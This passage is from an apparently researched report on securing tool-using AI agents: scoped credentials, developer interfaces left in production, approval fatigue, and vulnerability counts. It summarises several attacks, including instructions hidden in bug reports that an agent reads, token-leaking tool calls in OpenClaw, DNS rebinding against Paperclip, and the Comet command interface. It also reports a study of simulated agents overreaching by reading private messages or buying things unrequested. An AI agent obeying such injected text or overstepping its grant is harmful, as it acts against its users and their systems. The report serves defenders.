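Before each call, the checking layer confirms that the agent has a valid, unexpired token for the tool and that the values are within *params* and the operation within *scope*. If hostile text leads the agent to try loan 7317, the call fails because the token doesn't cover that loan. The definition doesn't limit the number of uses, so the agent could renew loan 7316 repeatedly within the ten minutes unless the lending service kept count.

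Capability tokens restrict only tools that comply with them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that the tools must use only system facilities that check capabilities. A token for one folder doesn't confine a tool that can open any file through the operating system.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends combining roles for broad permissions, attributes for the circumstances of each call, and capabilities for passing limited authority to another agent.

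Even a good rule can lose detail before it reaches the service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service verifies the credential and would deliver any message to anyone.

Let *P* be the set of effects that the user approved and *E* the set of effects that the credentials and checks allow. In simplified form, Zhou and Zhang's condition is *E* ⊆ *P*, which means the system allows only what the user approved. In the example, a message to Bob is in *E* but not in *P*. The fix is to enforce the approved recipient and content, either in the mail service's own checks or before the request reaches the service.

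### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The lending service can't apply a rule about readers if it doesn't know which reader is involved. Many current systems omit this information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* found that each call in Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS platform, can be traced to the agent's account but not to the person the agent is working for. MCP's standard tokens don't identify that person either.

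The library should give the assistant, each reader and each developer a separate identity. When the assistant acts for a reader, the service should receive both identities and allow only actions that both are permitted to take. The assistant's account might be able to renew any loan, but when acting for a reader, it could renew only that reader's loans. A librarian who used the public assistant still couldn't edit records through it, because the assistant doesn't have permission to edit them.

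The developer's account should work on a test copy of the catalogue and have no access to the live one. If a fault occurs only in the live system, an administrator can give the developer temporary access to investigate it. Separate accounts for librarians, the assistant and developers would also allow the library to see from its records which of them made a change.

Credentials should expire soon after the work that needs them ends. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes lingering authority, in which a permission granted for one part of a task remains valid after that part is finished. A system called PORTICO addresses this by issuing tokens with a time limit and revoking them when the subtask ends. A time limit alone is crude, because a token can outlast a short task or expire in the middle of a long one.

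Withdrawing a credential blocks new requests, but as Zhou and Zhang explain, it doesn't cancel a request that a service has already accepted or recall information already sent. Narrow credentials can also together permit more than the user intended. If a user wants one item and an agent passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one, they may buy two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it.

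MCP's rules cover part of this. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), published with the July revision of the specification, makes authorization optional, as the November 2025 revision did. The library's shared server, which ran any valid request from anyone, could therefore have complied with the specification. Servers that support authorization over a web connection should follow a procedure based on OAuth, a system for giving programs limited access on someone's behalf. A local server that exchanges data directly with the program that started it should instead take its credentials from its environment.

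Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers that use tokens to validate them, and requires clients to name the server they want a token for. This helps stop a token meant for the catalogue from working at the lending service. The July revision also lets a client start with few permissions and request more when an operation needs them. However, these rules apply only between an MCP client and a server. They don't describe the task or limit what one agent may pass on to another.

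### Developer interfaces in production

The safest way to handle a test panel is to leave its code out of the version that users receive, as MITRE advises. No setting can then turn the panel on, and nobody has to keep it patched. The developers can keep the panel in a separate build that works only with the test catalogue.

If the team needs the interface to diagnose live faults, the interface should stay off until an administrator turns it on, and ideally turn itself off after a set time. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents should be secure by default because ordinary users can't be expected to understand the consequences of each setting. The team should also test that turning the interface off stops it from accepting requests. Google's release notes suggest that part of ADK's web interface still accepted requests when it was off.

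The panel needs its own credentials. It should accept developers' accounts and reject readers' logins and the wrapper's secret. It should run each tool with the permissions of the developer who pressed the button. If it used the wrapper's account instead, anyone who got past the login could use the panel to act with the wrapper's permissions, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

The interface should log every request, including those it refuses. For instruments, Du and colleagues recommend logging the caller's verified identity, the tool, its checked values, the result and any override by an operator. The same records would suit a test panel.

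The log should be stored where neither the panel nor the agent can change it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 concept paper in which the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for logs that resist tampering by agents. The review also warns that a complete log can contain personal data and details of credentials, so the library would have to restrict who can read it.

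Finally, the team has to test whether its restrictions work. Testers often ask the agent to do something forbidden and see whether it complies. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should also look for unauthorized effects that remain possible, even if the agent didn't cause them during the test. For example, a model's refusal to edit a record doesn't show whether the test panel would allow the edit.

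A better test starts from the effect. For each change that the library wants to prevent, the testers list every route to it and try each route as every kind of caller. The results for a change to a live catalogue record should look like this:

| Route | Reader | Developer | Cataloguer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Test panel | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Direct call to the MCP server | Fails | Fails | Fails |
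| Staff cataloguing program | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

The one success is needed because otherwise the failures might only mean that the database was down. In the chat, the testers should send a prewritten tool call as well as an ordinary question, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the model makes the call. They should also check the record after each attempt, because a program can display an error after making a change. New features can add routes, so the team would have to repeat the test with each release.

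### Whether narrow permissions are worth the trouble

A common objection is that detailed permissions take too much work and end up protecting nobody. Somebody has to write the rules, and because they never cover everything, the user has to approve or deny the remaining requests. After enough prompts, the user approves everything.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. The developer of an ordinary program knows what it is supposed to do and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent may receive almost any task, from a user who may know nothing about security. More detailed rules can also cause mistakes. Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw has permissions at several levels, with complicated rules about which one takes priority, and they warn that users may weaken their protection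 by accident.

There is also evidence that people stop reading requests for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people do to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

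For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same action may be tired rather than content, so a product shouldn't turn those approvals into a permanent rule. Experience may also change how people supervise agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

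Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether rules written in advance would help. 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. One group approved or refused each action. A second group decided only the cases a model referred to them. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

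| | Approving every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group that chose its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Its members had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

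These results don't fit a simple account of fatigue, because the people who answered the most questions also blocked the most. But participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, too little to simulate a working day, and nothing real was at stake. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment, and the difference between that group and the second was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment is better evidence that people avoid committing to firm rules than that such rules don't work, since the 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to answer a question.

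Approval can fail even when people pay attention. The other product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, the assistant that fixes bugs on GitHub, started work when a repository's owner tagged a bug report. Its developers considered the tag consent to everything the assistant then did. But an outsider could hide instructions in the report that the assistant would read and the web page wouldn't display, so even an owner who read the page carefully would miss them.

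The objection is therefore strong against permissions that depend on frequently prompting the user, but much weaker against limits enforced by the service. A database account without write access, for example, requires no prompts. An administrator does have to set up and maintain the account, and some legitimate requests will fail until someone widens its permissions.

The system can then ask the user only about decisions that a person has to make. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests narrow credentials and logging for low-risk reading, checks by the service for medium-risk operations, and a person's approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover several related calls, as long as each stays within what the user agreed to. They also recommend that an agent look first for a way to do the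 task with the permissions it already has.

In the library, readers could renew their own loans without approval, because the lending service would refuse to renew anyone else's. Only changes to the catalogue would still need a librarian's approval.

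## How common and how serious these flaws are

Extra permissions and logins create some work for developers and users. Whether they are worth it depends partly on how often attackers find an unchecked interface and what they gain from it. Researchers have counted many flaws in agents but far fewer attacks.

### Counting OpenClaw's advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted them by the component where the flawed operation took place and compared the results with an earlier count of 190 advisories from February.

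| Component | February | April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Checks on shell commands | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Code that runs the agent's tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's input | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway, OpenClaw's control interface, had the most flaws in April. Seven were critical and 47 were high severity, together making up 45% of its flaws, slightly more than the container's 41%. The gateway stands out mainly because it had so many flaws and because an attacker who controls it can reach everything connected to it.

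Suwansathit and colleagues also identified the attack stages at which each component could help an intruder. Their six stages run from getting hostile content into the system to causing the final harm. They placed the gateway at three stages: running actions, obtaining credentials and gaining privileges.

Sorting flaws by component can separate those that have the same cause. In one advisory, OpenClaw checked message senders against an approved list by display name, so anyone on the same chat service could pass the check by changing their name to one on the list. This is an access control failure much like those in the gateway, but it counts as a messaging flaw. Suwansathit and colleagues do not report how often two people would have put an advisory in the same category.

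The ranking also changed quickly. In February, the checks on shell commands had more advisories than the gateway. The total number of advisories depends on the date too. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) puts it at over 255.

Adding up severity ratings doesn't measure the danger either, because attackers can combine flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws of moderate or high severity that together let an attacker use an agent's tool call to take control of the user's machine. A tool call could make OpenClaw send its gateway token to an attacker's server. With the token, the attacker could change which commands needed approval and then run any command.

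### A count based on users' reports

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines what OpenClaw's users and developers reported. The researchers collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 security-labelled issues from the project's GitHub page. They used two language models to narrow the posts to 1,218 candidates. They checked these and the issues by hand, kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern, and matched them to types of flaw in MITRE's CWE catalogue.

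Of the 521 labels this produced, 184 (35.3%) were for access failures, such as a missing login or an overly broad permission. Another 18.4% were for exposure of sensitive data, and 16.7% were for injection, in which untrusted input influences the model or runs as code.

Two people reviewed each report, and a third settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.875 for the posts and 0.905 for the issues. The reviewers therefore sorted the reports consistently, though the reports themselves could still be wrong.

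The 35.3% is a share of labels, and one report could receive several. Reddit posts averaged two labels each and GitHub issues about one, so Reddit supplied 63% of the labels from 47% of the reports. The models may also have missed relevant posts. Akhond and colleagues found no relevant posts in a sample of 200 that both models had rejected, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of around 1.5%. At that rate, the models would have missed hundreds of reports among more than 20,000 rejected posts. Akhond and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds.

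Both studies found that access control is a major problem in OpenClaw, but their percentages aren't comparable because 25.7% refers to where flaws occurred and 35.3% to the type of flaw reported.

### What the counts leave out

Neither study can show whether OpenClaw is less safe than other agents. That comparison requires a rate, such as the number of flaws found per hour of searching or successful attacks per thousand installations. A count alone partly reflects how hard people looked. The first 73 OpenClaw advisories, for instance, came from one coordinated audit.

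An advisory also isn't evidence of an attack. GCVE's record for one OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-41370, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Akhond and colleagues also warn that they didn't confirm whether attackers could exploit the weaknesses in their reports. Neither count measures harm, such as stolen data or lost money.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) comes closer to giving a rate across products. It reports that 91.8% of the publicly reachable MCP servers tested had no OAuth login, and that 687 tools offered shell commands without any access control. The second result is more worrying, because some of the servers without OAuth may have had another kind of login or offered only public information. The set of reachable servers also changes quickly, with 41.6% disappearing between measurements about three days apart.

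### Paperclip

The evidence about a flaw can change within months, as it did for Paperclip, an open-source control interface for teams of agents. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) explains how a stranger could run commands on a Paperclip server. By default, anyone could register without confirming an email address, and new users could approve their own credential for sending instructions to Paperclip.

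That credential should not have been enough, because Paperclip let only administrators create a new company, its term for an organization staffed by agents. But anyone with the credential could import a company, which had the same effect. An imported company could include an agent whose settings named a command for the server to run.

The flaw, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum severity score of 10. Since version 2026.416.0, Paperclip has required administrator rights to import a new company as well as to create one. People can still register freely, but registering no longer lets them take control of the server.

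Evidence that attackers used the flaw took months to appear:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 April | CISA classifies exploitation as "proof of concept", meaning that a working demonstration exists |
| June | Rapid7, a security company, publishes a program that automates the attack |
| 5 August | Journalists find no report of real attacks |
| 17 August | ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists the flaw as exploited |

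The August search for attacks comes from The Hacker News' *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Attackers Run Host Commands via Malicious Agent Imports* (2026). At that time the flaw was also missing from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, though The Hacker News cautioned that this didn't rule out attacks. SC Media described in detail how an attacker could take over Paperclip, but it was reporting the researchers' findings and named no victim.

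ENISA's listing is different because it reports successful exploitation. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, says ENISA compiles its catalogue through the EU's network of incident response teams. According to GCVE, the listing is based on a report from one of these teams and has a confidence of 75%. The listing doesn't identify the attacker or the type of attack.

Somebody therefore probably broke into a real Paperclip server. The listing doesn't show how many servers attackers reached or what they did there. The same GCVE record includes a statistical forecast from 16 September, which gave the flaw a 19% chance of being exploited in the following 30 days. That was higher than for 97% of the flaws in the forecast.

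Langflow, a tool for building agents, has a listing like Paperclip's. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that CISA added a Langflow flaw to its catalogue in August after finding evidence of attacks. The flaw let callers without a login run code by combining several of Langflow's functions.

### Attacks on decoys

Researchers can also observe attackers through a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a vulnerable system and records what visitors do. In an early trial, GreyNoise put MCP honeypots on the internet. Scanners found every one within days, but nobody tried an attack specific to MCP.

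Attackers have since become more interested. OffSeq summarizes an experiment in which unnamed researchers ran an MCP honeypot that required no login from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 sent MCP messages, and 24 went on to exploit it. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. With only 24 attackers, one or two busy ones could account for much of that rise.

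The most direct evidence about developer interfaces comes from Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, which shows that attackers look for test interfaces in agent software and use them. The security company's honeypots recorded attacks on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models and tools. Some attackers exploited a faulty login check on its MCP gateway. Others exploited the feature developers use to test MCP servers, which let them run commands.

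eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers at Wiz's honeypots tried to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Other observations support Wiz's. *InferD* (2026) describes an attempt to steal credentials through LiteLLM at another honeypot. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Scans for LiteLLM/Starlette (CVE-2026-42271, CVE-2026-48710)* reports searches for vulnerable servers, though a search isn't yet an attack.

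Honeypots show what attackers attempt, but not how often they succeed against real organizations, which may have better protection. They are also a poor way to study flaws on personal computers, because these decoy servers wait for connections from the internet, while a hostile web page that attacks an agent on loopback sends its requests inside the victim's own machine. The lack of recorded attacks of that kind is therefore only weak evidence that they don't happen.

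### The argument that a local attacker has already won

Developers sometimes dismiss a flaw in a local interface on the grounds that anyone able to exploit it could do as much damage without it. The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker can use the interface only after gaining access to the user's machine.
2. Anyone with access to the machine can already do everything the user can do.
3. The interface can't do anything that the user can't.
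4. A flaw matters only if it gives an attacker an ability they didn't already have.

The conclusion is that a missing check on a local interface doesn't matter.

The argument is persuasive for malware that already has the user's full privileges, because a login would hardly slow it down and developers have limited time to fix flaws.

The argument's weakness is that "access" means different things in its first two premises. An attacker who can get a request to an unchecked interface can exploit it, but must be able to run programs of their choice with the user's full privileges to do everything the user can. The argument works only for callers who can do both.

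The fourth premise is also slightly too strong. Even if a flaw gives an attacker no new ability, it can make an attack easier to automate or harder to trace. Those benefits are usually smaller, so the main test is whether the caller gains authority.

| Caller | What the caller can already do | What an unchecked interface may add | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of a laptop | Control the whole machine | Nothing on that machine | Yes |
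| Employee on a managed device | Use their own account, within the employer's limits | The authority of another account that the agent uses | Only if the agent has no more authority than the employee |
| Customer of a hosted agent | Use the service as the provider allows | Access to the provider's systems or other customers' data | No |
| Web page | Run code inside the browser's restrictions | Control of an agent outside the browser | No |
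| Another program on the machine | Anything from very little to everything the user can do | Whatever the agent can do and the program can't | Only if the program has the user's full privileges |

Someone who opens a debug console on their own laptop to get past the wrapper's rules isn't attacking anyone, because they could change the wrapper's code or delete their files without an agent. The rules may still prevent serious mistakes, but they aren't a security boundary against the owner. This changes when the agent uses an outside service, because owning the laptop doesn't give anyone a right to other people's records on that service.

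When the user is an employee, how serious the flaw is depends on whose permissions the agent uses. Suppose a company lets its staff ask an agent about sales figures but blocks the agent's export tool in the wrapper. If the agent logs in to the sales database as the employee, and the employee may already export data with another program, an unchecked debug interface gives the employee little extra access. If the agent uses a shared company account with wider permissions, the interface gives the employee those permissions too.

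The company may also have stored the shared account's password on the employee's laptop, in a file the employee can read. The employee then already had the extra authority, and requiring a login on the debug interface would not remove it. To remove it, the company would have to keep the password on a server or give the agent an account with fewer permissions.

A hosted agent runs on a machine the customer does not own. The provider may describe an interface as local because it accepts connections only from inside a container, but customers may be able to run code in that container as part of the service, as Eykholt and colleagues did on the platform they tested. Having local access to the container does not mean that a customer already controls the provider's network.

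A web page can attack a developer interface even when the interface accepts only local connections, as Oasis Security's researchers showed with Paperclip. In its default mode for a developer's own computer, Paperclip accepted connections only on loopback and treated every one as an administrator's. The researchers used DNS rebinding to get a web page past the browser's protections and send commands to Paperclip. If the developer opened the page, it could run programs with the developer's privileges.

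Researchers have demonstrated this attack, but it isn't known to have been used. The Hacker News notes that they verified it in Firefox on a Mac, so it may not work in every browser. Paperclip now rejects unapproved host names before identifying the caller. The official advisory doesn't list a version with this fix, but The Hacker News found it in the code of version 2026.416.0. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that local mode should also require a login, which would protect against callers that aren't browsers.

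Other programs on the machine vary the most in how much they gain from these flaws, because some already have more access than others. GitLab describes another flaw in Paperclip's local mode that let a caller without a login set a command that Paperclip would later run. Malware with the user's full privileges wouldn't need this flaw, but a program in a sandbox that blocks the user's files and still allows loopback connections could use it to escape. A program running under a different person's account on the same computer could also exploit the flaw.

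The agent may also hold authority that even the user's other programs lack. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that log in to an outside service once, with powerful credentials, and use that login for every caller. Others let any program that contacts them control the user's mouse, keyboard and browser. Malware might be able to steal the login credentials from a file, but perhaps not if the operating system protects them. Requests that malware sends through the server also look to the outside service like the agent's normal work.

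### The dispute over Comet

A disagreement about Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, was largely about what an attacker needs before a flaw counts. On 19 November 2025, SquareX, which sells browser security, reported that Comet had an undocumented interface for running commands on the user's computer. Browsers normally prevent web pages and extensions from running such commands.

SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes two extensions that came with Comet and that users couldn't see in its extension list or turn off. One, which carried out the agent's actions, could use the command interface, and SquareX said it could do so without the user's explicit permission. The extensions communicated only with Perplexity's web pages, so an ordinary website couldn't directly send them commands.

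For its demonstration, SquareX replaced the other built-in extension with a malicious copy. The copy altered one of Perplexity's pages. That page passed a command to the agent's extension, and Comet then ran ransomware on the computer. To install the copy, SquareX had to turn on Comet's developer mode and load the extension by hand.

Perplexity emphasized that precondition in its response. A spokesperson told Help Net Security (*Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*) that the video showed a person performing the actions SquareX attributed to Comet's agent, and called the claim about missing consent "categorically false". According to Perplexity, users set up local MCP servers themselves and specify the command to run, and Comet asks for confirmation before any further command.

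SquareX replied that it had never claimed Comet installed the malicious extension. It said it had used the extension to show the danger without breaking into Perplexity's systems, and that a real attacker would more likely exploit a flaw in one of Perplexity's web pages or interfere with the network connection. SquareX also said that its researchers hadn't set up a local MCP server or given any extra consent, and that others had reproduced the attack on their own machines.

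The argument about local access supports Perplexity's view of the demonstration, because someone at an unlocked computer who can turn on developer mode can usually run ransomware directly. The demonstration would matter more if an attacker persuaded the user to install the extension, because an extension ordinarily can't run programs outside the browser.

SquareX's broader concern remains despite this argument. An attacker who took control of one of Perplexity's pages could go from having only a web page's abilities to controlling the user's computer. Comet's users therefore depended on the security of Perplexity's website as well as the browser's. Perplexity objected that SquareX knew nothing about its internal safeguards. That is a fair point about how likely such a break-in was, but an intruder could still have done just as much.

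Perplexity's and SquareX's accounts of consent may describe different routes. Comet could have asked permission when a user added a local MCP server through its settings, while the underlying interface accepted commands from the built-in extension without checking that anyone had agreed. That would fit both Perplexity's description and SquareX's result, but neither company published enough detail to confirm it.

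SquareX said it had notified Perplexity on 4 November and received no response. It had also asked Perplexity to tell users about the capability and let them opt out. After the report appeared, Perplexity disabled the interface in an unannounced update. It later confirmed the change to Help Net Security and attributed it to an "abundance of caution", saying the publicity might lead others to try new attacks. It did not accept that the report was right.
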